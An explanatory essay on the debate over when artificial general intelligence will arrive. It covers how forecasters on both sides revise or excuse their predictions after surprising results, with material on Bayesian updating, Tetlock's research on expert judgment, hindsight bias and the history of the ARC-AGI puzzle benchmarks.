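# How both sides of the AI timelines debate reinterpret surprising results, and how criteria fixed in advance could limit it

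## The dispute over when AGI will arrive, and the parts of a forecast that can be revised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will exist. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years but usually quote a single number, most often the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance. People with short timelines think AGI is likely within a few years, while people with long timelines think it is likely a decade or more away.

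Very few of these forecasts have come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since without them nobody can check how reliable a forecaster is. For now, the two camps argue over indirect evidence such as test scores, product launches and company revenue. Between 2023 and 2025 that evidence surprised both camps at different times, and people on both sides often reinterpreted the results instead of saying they had been wrong.

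### The two camps

Many of the people who build the most capable systems hold short timelines. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, a guide by Hastings-Woodhouse from October 2025, collects statements from the heads of three leading labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful AI within two or three years, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build it. Outside the labs, the best-known short-timelines document is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and each generation of systems then helps build a better one more and more quickly.

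The case for this view rests largely on trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and about every four months in 2024 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for OpenAI's GPT-4. AI could also overcome the remaining obstacles itself if it becomes good enough at AI research.

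Broader groups give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in April and May 2026 the median AI expert on a standing panel put AGI at 2050. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is later. Treating the experts' medians as a single forecast puts that date between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8).

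Academic economists are harder to assign to either side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they expected AI in 2030 to far exceed the systems of the time, but expected output, productivity and employment to stay close to their historical trends. They gave only a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress. According to the abstract, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year. So a person can agree with the labs about what AI will be able to do and still be sceptical about its economic effects.

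People with long timelines mostly accept the trends but question what they measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and tasks with clear right answers are the easiest both to score and to train an AI on. Hastings-Woodhouse objects that real jobs consist of overlapping tasks that depend on context an AI does not have. Automated researchers would also need chips to run their experiments, so a hardware shortage could hold them back however clever they were. Much of the dispute is about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to messy ones, and how much research can speed up with a fixed supply of chips.

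What counts as a bold or cautious forecast has changed. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who used to put human-level AI decades away, now say it is about ten years away. A forecast of 2035 would have looked bold in 2022, when the median in a large survey of AI researchers was 2060, but it is now seen as cautious.

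### Which number, and of what

Two forecasters who agree on the probabilities can still quote different years for AGI if one gives the median and the other gives the mode. The median year is the one by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the modal year is the single most likely one. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spread the other 50% thinly over the rest of the century. The modal year would then be 2027, and the median would be the end of 2030.

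This lopsided shape is common in AGI forecasts because, as 80,000 Hours explains, the AI industry can grow very fast only until about 2028 to 2032, while it can still draw chips, electricity and engineers away from other uses. After that, growth will have to wait for new factories. Anyone who accepts this will put a hump of probability in the next few years and a long tail after it, so the mode will come before the median.

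Coverage of AI 2027 shows the confusion that can arise when people compare different kinds of forecast figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the same day as the scenario, explained that the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still the modal year, the one considered most likely. Nine months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed the date back. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the reporters had compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind, which made the change look bigger than it was.

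Definitions matter even more. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two targets sound similar, but the medians are 69 years apart. According to the RAND review, however, wording does not explain the whole dispute, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data under the same definition.

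One way to fix a definition is to write a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether a forecast came true. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has had such a rule for "general AI" since 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus wording for its own market, lists as one condition a two-hour conversation by text, images and audio in which judges try to expose the machine. The system must also have robotic skills, broad expertise and the ability to explain what it does. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set an easier Metaculus question that leaves out the robotics, among other things. At the end of October 2025, the estimate was October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one.

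### How opinion swung between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, and forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved much earlier around that time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the Metaculus date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The median forecast among surveyed AI researchers was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

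Timelines shortened again in late 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI introduced o1 and o3. These reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they did well on mathematics and programming problems that earlier systems had failed to solve. Enthusiasts hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would also make AI better at everything else.

By the second half of 2025 many of them had lost that hope. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons. The new models were much better at mathematics and code, but could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. More than two thirds of their improvement seemed to come from thinking longer, which adds to the cost of every question, and the industry lacked the chips to multiply thinking time again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that AI was becoming impressive as fast as one camp had predicted but useful only as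 fast as the other had, so each camp could see the same year as support for its view.

80,000 Hours says that the Metaculus date for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Metaculus' own pages also show the date moving later and ending at roughly the same point, but they suggest a starting forecast of 2030 rather than 2031. An undated old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives 4 April 2030. It shows 1,499 forecasters, against about 1,800 in October 2025, so it probably predates that month. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises a forum post, apparently from February 2025, that also put the median at mid-2030. The later figures in the table come from Metaculus too, the one for March 2026 through a copy that Longterm Wiki saved.

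| Date of the estimate | Metaculus estimate for general AI | Distance from that date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (probable) | 4 April 2030 | about 5 years |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | about 7½ years |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | about 6½ years |
| November 2026 or later | 15 April 2030 | about 3½ years |

During 2025, Metaculus's forecast date slipped by about three years. The middle 50% of the forecast had ranged from October 2026 to April 2038. By late 2026, the forecast date was back within two weeks of where it had started, with much less time left before it.

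Forecasts began moving earlier again in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, both far better than their predecessors at long programming tasks. A combined forecast like that of Metaculus can change just because different people take part, so it helps to follow individuals. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this for forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts. Most had moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, nearly all who changed during 2025 moved later, and everyone who changed between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The post warns that the forecasters used different definitions, which sometimes changed from year to year, and that the chart rounds their forecasts to four dates. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as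 in the past. The AI 2027 team, which had lengthened its timelines in 2025, now thought an AI better than the best human AI researchers was likely in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

Opinion about when AGI will arrive changed more than the pace of AI progress did, and much of that change came from how people read the evidence. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best available model improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, with no slowdown in the months when forecasters were pushing their dates back. The pessimists of late 2025 were judging whether the gains would last and whether anyone could use them. An index of test scores cannot settle either question, so it does not show that they were foolish. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later found that most forecasts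 from 2025 had underestimated the pace of progress, those of superforecasters most of all.

### Four parts that can give way

A forecaster who gives a year for AGI also makes claims about what kind of system will exist by then, which test results would show that it is getting closer, what causes progress, and whether those causes will continue. When a result comes as a surprise, the date or at least one of these other claims must be wrong. The result alone does not settle which, so the forecaster has some freedom to choose what to revise. The four people in the following examples are invented.

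A professor with long timelines says in 2024 that an AI able to solve unpublished, research-level mathematics problems would be showing real reasoning. A year later, a system solves them. The professor leaves the forecast at 2055 and revises the test instead, now saying that such problems mainly reward a good memory for techniques.

An engineer at an AI lab predicts AGI by the end of 2025. In December the engineer says 2027, just as confidently, without mentioning the earlier prediction. A changed date is the easiest kind of revision for an outsider to catch, because anyone can compare the two dates.

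An investor who made the same prediction as the engineer keeps the date but changes the definition of AGI. The investor had predicted a system that could do any office job. In December, the investor announces that AGI has arrived because AI now writes most of the code at several software companies.

The last part of a forecast that can be revised is the explanation. An economist who expected slow progress might see AI systems double their scores in a year, attribute this to a burst of spending on chips that nobody can repeat, and still expect AGI in the 2050s. The claim about spending is an auxiliary explanation, which is an added claim about causes that lets a forecaster keep their main view after a surprise. It may well be true. If it is, scores should level off when spending does, and the economist could state that prediction in advance.

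Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people who are impressed by the pace of AI often accuse the other side of constantly moving the goalposts. Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success or failure after a result is known, without admitting an error. The accusation fits the investor at least as well as the professor. It would not fit an engineer who said "I expected this by now and I was wrong" and gave a later date.

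A revision can be justified even if it comes after the result, because forecasters are supposed to learn from results. Sometimes the test was bad. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to separate one system from another. They add that questions from widely used benchmarks have turned up in the training data of AI models. A professor who discovered such a leak would be right to trust the score less, even if the discovery was convenient.

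However, a professor who has learned something about the test and a professor who is protecting a forecast may say exactly the same words. They are easier to tell apart with pre-registration, which means publishing a prediction, its resolution criterion and what the result would imply about AGI before the result is known. In 2024 the professor could have named the problems, the score that would count as solving them, the checks against leaked answers, and how many years earlier the forecast would move if a system reached that score. Most reinterpreting happens when people decide what a surprise along the way implies about AGI. A Metaculus question covers the prediction and the criterion, but forecasters don't have to state in advance what they would conclude from such a surprise.

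## How to tell a justified revision from an excuse

It helps to know how far a result should have moved a forecast before weighing the forecaster's reasons for revising it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence, lets us calculate this if the forecaster wrote down a few probabilities before seeing the result.

### How far a result should move a belief

Suppose a reader gives short timelines a probability of 25% and long timelines 75%, or odds of 1 to 3. Over the next year, several labs will try to get an AI system to pass a difficult test. People who expect short timelines think there is a 60% chance that at least one lab will succeed, while people who expect long timelines put the chance at 15%.

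The likelihood ratio is how probable a result was on one view divided by how probable it was on the other. A pass therefore has a ratio of 60 ÷ 15 = 4 in favour of the short view. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If a system passes, the odds on the short view rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. If every system fails, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 85, or about 0.47, because failure had a 40% chance on the short view and an 85% chance on the long one. The odds on the short view then fall to about 0.16:1, a probability of about 14%.

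A pass raises the reader's belief by 32 percentage points and a failure lowers it by only 11, but the reader thinks a pass is unlikely. Its probability is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15, or about 26%. The average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities (a 26% chance of ending at 57% and a 74% chance of ending at 14%), is 25%, the same as the reader's original belief.

The same is true with any other numbers. A reader who expected next year's evidence to raise a belief on average would have good reason to raise it today. So nobody can expect the evidence, on average, to move their belief in either direction. A reader can still expect a small confirmation most of the time. The reader in this example has a 74% chance of ending the year a little surer of the long view, and a 26% chance of moving a long way towards the short one. A forecaster who accepts the small confirmations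 and explains away the large surprise is breaking the rule, even if each explanation sounds reasonable.

A correct prediction is weak evidence for a side if its opponents predicted the same thing, because the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave the result is then close to 1. The extreme case is a belief that fits every outcome. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes the Roman physician Galen, who wrote that everyone who drank a certain remedy recovered, except for the people it did not help, who all died. Galen concluded that the remedy "fails only in incurable cases", so no number of deaths could have counted against it.

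People can disagree in good faith about the inputs. If the long view implied a 30% chance of a pass and not 15%, the ratio is 2, and the reader should end up at 40% instead of 57%. Arguments after a surprise are often about this one number. The rule is also limited because it divides belief only among the views already on the list, and sometimes a result is improbable on all of them. AI that does excellent mathematics but cannot reliably book a flight surprised many people on both sides, and the sensible response may have been to think of a third view.

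### What experts did when they were wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years recording the forecasts of political experts and what they did when the forecasts failed. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), he described how experts on the left and the right had both been wrong about the Soviet Union and had both rationalised their mistakes. He calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which each side concludes that it was right whatever happens.

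Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contains the main results, which cover 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position, and the expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

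In one part of the project, Tetlock asked experts to make what the book calls reputational bets. Before an event, they stated how confident they were in their own understanding of the situation, how likely the event was if they were right, and how likely it was if a rival understanding was right. These are the same three quantities as the reader's 25%, 60% and 15%, so Tetlock could calculate how much each expert's confidence should change by their own answers. After the event, Tetlock asked for their confidence again and compared the actual change with the calculated one.

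How much the experts revised their beliefs depended on how they thought. Tetlock placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, to "foxes", who combine many small ones and are more critical of themselves. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs whose forecasts had failed made only 19% of the change that Bayes' rule required, while foxes made 59%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. When the forecasts had come true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

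Foxes revised their beliefs too little, but by about the same fraction whether the news was good or bad for them. Hedgehogs were reluctant almost only when the news was bad for them. The table applies these percentages to the reader in the example, who leans towards the long view and is therefore "wrong" if a system passes. This is only an illustration, because Tetlock's figures are averages over many experts and events.

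| How the reader updates | Belief in the short view after a pass (26% likely) | After a failure (74% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, by Bayes' rule | 57% | 14% | 25% |
| Like a fox | 44% | 18% | 25% |
| Like a hedgehog | 31% | 16% | 20% |

The fox learns slowly but isn't biased towards either view. The hedgehog, before anyone has run the test, can expect their belief in the short view to fall on average from 25% to 20%. A pass still raises that belief, but a failure more than cancels it. After a pass on one test and a failure on a second, equally telling one, a reader following Bayes' rule would be at about 39%, while the hedgehog would be at about 20%. A hedgehog who leaned towards the short view would drift in the other direction. A cautious forecaster and a biased one can respond similarly to a single surprise, so it helps to check how someone treats welcome results as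 well as unwelcome ones.

Collins also notes that few of the experts spontaneously considered how likely an event was if their own understanding was mistaken. Without that probability, they can't calculate a likelihood ratio, so there is no agreed amount by which a failed prediction should lower their confidence.

### The seven defences

LeCompte lists seven defences that the experts used after their forecasts failed. The right-hand column of the table gives a condition under which each defence would be sound.

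| Defence | When it would be sound |
|---|---|
| The test of the forecast was flawed | Someone can point to the flaw, and the forecaster would also have objected to a result they liked |
| An outside shock got in the way | The forecast named the conditions it depended on, and the shock broke one of them |
| It almost happened | The forecaster makes the same allowance for rivals |
| The forecast was right and only the timing was wrong | The forecaster counts the missed date as an error and commits to a new one |
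| Nobody can predict such things | The original probability already reflected that much doubt |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster had said beforehand which error would be worse |
| It was bad luck | Misses come about as often as the stated probabilities imply |

Tetlock's experts did badly on the third condition. Collins reports that they often said a near miss should not count against them, but almost none excused near misses by people who had wrongly predicted the opposite. Tetlock also rescored the forecasts with partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous.

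Bad luck is the easiest defence to check, given enough forecasts. Someone who makes ten unrelated forecasts at 80% should expect about two misses. If the 80% was right, five or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time, so when a forecaster blames luck for a fifth miss, it is more likely that the 80% was too high.

The "right mistake" defense needs particular care in a debate about a dangerous technology. A person might reasonably say that it is better to prepare for AGI too early than too late. That is a reason to prepare even if the probability is low, but it doesn't justify stating a higher probability than the evidence supports, which would mix a warning with a forecast.

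*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) distinguishes whether such defences are reasonable from whether they work. An outside shock may really have happened. But the pattern across many forecasts should make people suspicious, because experts find shocks and near misses when they were wrong and hardly ever when they were right.

### Why memory is a poor record

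Telling a justified revision from an excuse depends on knowing what the forecaster thought beforehand, and people are bad at remembering that. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible endings. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different ending had happened. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, judging from the account alone. People gave an ending a higher probability if they had been told it happened. The uninformed group put a British victory at about one in three, while the group told that the British had won put it at more than half. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

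Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they had asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

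Hindsight bias distorts the likelihood ratio. If a system passes the test in the example and people with long timelines misremember the 15% chance they gave it as 40%, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the reader moves from 25% to 33% instead of 57%. Everyone involved may be sincere. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, and other people's as less accurate.

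A published probability is harder to reinterpret later than a forecast in words. "I doubt that AI will manage this soon" could have meant 5% or 40%, and the forecaster may no longer remember which.

### Explanations that predict something new

Nobody can write down every possible complication in advance, and good explanations often come afterwards. *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, a 1970 essay by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, offers a way to judge such explanations. Lakatos observed that scientists rarely give up a theory's central claims because of one failed prediction, and instead change one of the surrounding assumptions. He called such a change progressive if it predicts new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. He called a research programme degenerating if its supporters keep adding assumptions that only accommodate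 predictions that have already failed.

In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier twice kept Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit, and only the first planet was found. Uranus was straying from the orbit that the theory implied, so he calculated where a planet pulling on it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet close to the Sun, which came to be known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

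Both proposals began as auxiliary explanations, and both were respectable because astronomers knew where to look to test them. They differed in what the searches found. An explanation of an AI result is therefore not discredited just because it rescues somebody's timeline. An engineer who attributes a slow year to a shortage of chips should expect the labs with the most chips to have slowed the least. If the engineer will not name an observation of this kind, the explanation offers only reassurance.

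The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit. A degenerating theory can recover, so the standard never requires anyone to abandon it. Lakatos largely conceded this and held that a person may rationally stay with a losing programme as long as they do not deny its poor record. The problem is easier to fix for a forecast, because the forecaster can also set a date for checking the explanation.

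### Moving too often

People can revise a view too little, by clinging to it, or too much, for example by lengthening a timeline after every disappointing product and shortening it after every impressive demonstration.

Frequent revision is not in itself a fault. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that, in a large forecasting tournament, how often people updated their beliefs was one of the main predictors of their accuracy. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that updates usually come in small steps, such as 60%, 58%, 57% and 63% for a candidate's chance of winning, with fast moves when something big happens.

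Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed how to tell when beliefs change too much. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. People whose movement exceeds that fall on average are changing their minds more than they are learning.

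Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to either 100% or 0%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If the first toss lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the total movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

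A single series of forecasts has to be very erratic before this test can show anything. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above 2.69 should happen less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Someone who kept swinging between 30% and 70% would add 0.16 with each swing, so they would need about eight swings to pass even the lower figure. The test has no cutoff for too little movement in a single series, since a Bayesian who sees no striking news may hardly move.

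The test becomes useful when it is applied to many forecasts together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting exchange moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very short-lived fluctuations. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to Americans' expectations about their wages and found that movement was more than five times the fall in uncertainty. People also reacted more strongly to offers that were better than they had expected, a bias much like the hedgehogs'.

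The test detects beliefs that keep swinging back towards 50%, but it is poor at detecting a steady drift towards one answer. It would therefore be better at identifying a forecaster who follows the headlines than one who explains away every surprise.

The test also doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person if the range of possible values is wide enough, so judging a moving date also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The middle half of Metaculus' forecast for general AI once spanned about eleven and a half years. If the distribution were bell-shaped, its variance would be about 70 squared years, which is the expected sum of the squared moves before the question is settled. The squared moves between the four dates in the earlier table add up to about 17. The comparison is rough, because Metaculus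 reports a median and not a mean, and a full test would need to account for how much the range narrowed over the same months. Still, a three-year swing in such an uncertain forecast is not good evidence that anybody was irrational.

### One forecaster or several

A reader who treats a whole camp as one person can easily see goalpost moving where there is none. Suppose one sceptic says in 2020 that AI will not write working software, a second says in 2022 that it will not solve olympiad mathematics, and a third says in 2024 that it will not run a small business. By 2026 AI has done the first two. Someone reading the old articles in order would think the sceptics had retreated from software to mathematics to business. But the third sceptic never said anything about software or mathematics, and may have expected AI to succeed at both.

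Journalists unintentionally strengthen the illusion that people are revising their claims. When they want a sceptical comment, they call someone whose objection still stands, so the quoted position retreats year after year even if no individual sceptic changes their mind. Likewise, if one enthusiast predicts AGI in 2025, another in 2027 and a third in 2030, reporters will tend to quote someone whose date has not yet passed, and AGI will always seem a few years away.

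To support an accusation of goalpost moving, a critic needs two dated statements by the same person about the same thing. The LessWrong chart of changing timelines came closer to this standard than most commentary because it tracked individuals.

Showing that a camp's members were consistent does not show that they were right. Suppose two sceptics named different tests for the same reason, and AI passed both. If each pass had a likelihood ratio of 4 against their shared reasoning and the tests were independent, the ratios multiply to 16. A reader who started out 25% confident that the reasoning was wrong should now be 84% confident, even though neither sceptic changed their test.

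### Four questions to ask of any revision

These questions concern how much credit a forecaster deserves for a revision. A claim used as an excuse may still be true, so it needs checking on its merits.

*Did the forecaster state the revision beforehand?* A forecaster meets this standard by writing "if a system passes this test before 2026, I will move my median five years earlier", and then doing so when one passes. Few revisions meet it, although registration forms that ask how probable a result is under each view would make it easier. Failing it is not very damaging, and mostly means that the judgment has to depend more on the other three questions.

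*Would the forecaster have made the revision if the result had gone the other way?* People tend to examine unwelcome evidence much harder than welcome evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, people who read balanced arguments on gun control or affirmative action came to hold their existing opinions more strongly, especially the best informed and most committed. Tetlock's experts applied a similar double standard to new data. LeCompte reports that foxes admitted this double standard reluctantly, while hedgehogs defended it by saying that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny.

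A person's past statements are often fair evidence of how they would have treated the opposite result. A professor who cited low scores on a benchmark in 2023 as proof that AI could not reason cannot call the same benchmark meaningless in 2025 without withdrawing the earlier argument. Some flaws do undermine only one kind of result. Leaked answers are a reason to distrust a high score but not a low one, because a system that fails even with the answers in its training data has failed badly. The professor should still look equally hard for flaws whether the scores are high or low.

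One test is whether the revision predicts anything new. If it doesn't, it might still be correct, but no one will be able to find out. "The test only rewarded memory" implies that the same system will do much worse on new problems of equal difficulty, which someone can check within weeks. "AGI is still coming, just later" implies very little until it includes a date and some earlier milestones.

*Did the forecaster admit the earlier error?* The size of the error depends on the original probability. If AGI did not arrive by 2025, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance was only slightly wrong, while one who gave it 90% was badly wrong and should now be less confident in general. The second forecaster might say "my timelines have lengthened slightly" and give AGI by 2027 a 90% chance. That reports the new date accurately but omits the failure of the earlier 90% forecast, which is the fact most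 relevant to whether anyone should believe the new one.

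## Downgrading a test after AI passes it

Enthusiasts usually accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts when sceptics downgrade a test that an AI system has passed. Before the result, a sceptic says that the test requires some human ability, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Afterwards, the sceptic says that it only required something less, such as a good memory or a lot of trial and error.

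Downgrading a test after an AI passes it is not always an excuse, because a pass is evidence about the test as well as the AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system can really reason, and a 20% chance that the test has a shortcut, a way to pass without reasoning. A system that can reason will always pass. One that can't will find the shortcut half the time, if there is one. The chance of a pass is then 10% + (90% × 20% × 50%), or 19%. If the system passes, Bayes' rule raises the reader's belief that it can reason from 10% to 53%, and the belief that the test has a shortcut from 20% to 58%. A sceptic who started with these beliefs would be right to trust the test less, but should also become more confident that the AI can reason.

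### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher who worked at Google, introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. He therefore tried to give every puzzle its own rule, and used only ideas that small children understand, such as counting and symmetry.

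In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than $1 million for systems that did well on the puzzles. In Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet doubted that a large language model would reach 80% within a year. If one did, he would want to know how, because a system trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He said that even a fair solution would not necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be "a huge milestone on the way".

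A clip that Patel published the same month, *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* (2024), gives a different impression. Asked whether a score of 80% within a year would mean AGI, Chollet answered "quite possibly yes", then added the condition that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. Patel left this condition out of the title.

OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December, as Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported, and critics soon objected to its cost. In ARC Prize's announcement, Chollet called o3 a step change in what AI could do. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as achieving AGI, because o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He added that AGI would be here once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

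Chollet's view on whether a pass would mean AGI had barely changed. He had already hedged in June, when he also admitted that some puzzles resembled one another and said he wanted to release a new version to fix such flaws. His low opinion of the old test also led him to make a prediction about the next version. According to Maginative, he said early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95%. A cheaper setting of o3 later scored about 4% on the new version.

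His doubt about language models held up less well. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop founded, classes o3 as a "large reasoning model" and notes that plain language models still do badly on the original puzzles. Chollet had drawn this distinction in advance, although it could look like a convenient one made afterwards. He told Patel in June 2024 that models lacked the ability to adapt while working on a problem. Patel answered that many believers in scaling agreed, and thought labs could add this ability fairly easily. Chollet replied that it was "the important part", not a technical detail.

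Both sides therefore expected success to depend on the same ingredient, so o3's use of it is not evidence for either. They disagreed about how hard it would be to add, and OpenAI had a working version within six months, which favours the believers in scaling. Chollet easily passes the first and third of the four questions but does less well on the fourth, because reclassifying o3 does not make "pretty skeptical" a good forecast of what the labs could do in a year.

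### Two successors, and a third on the way

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. An AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level.

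The table shows how quickly scores rose. The latest figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Scores within a row are only roughly comparable, because competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware and the labs' own models don't have to.

| Version | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, competition winner, 2020 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
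| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, competition winner, 2025 | 91.25%, competition winner, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, at release | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra with an adapter, September 2026 |

The third jump was the most sudden. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning between moves.

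Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize foundation expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recalls that expectation and acknowledges that it now holds only for brute-force methods. It also repeats the foundation's statement at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

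Passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. A system that fails such a test is not AGI, but one that passes may not be either, so it is not dishonest to treat the two results differently. But the foundation meant its leaderboard to help the public sense "how close" AI was to human-level intelligence. If a score of 0.5% showed that AI was far away, 99.9% must show that it is much closer. ARC Prize accepts this, calling the result "meaningful progress towards generalization". A sceptic who cited the low score in spring and ignored the high one in autumn would fail the second question.

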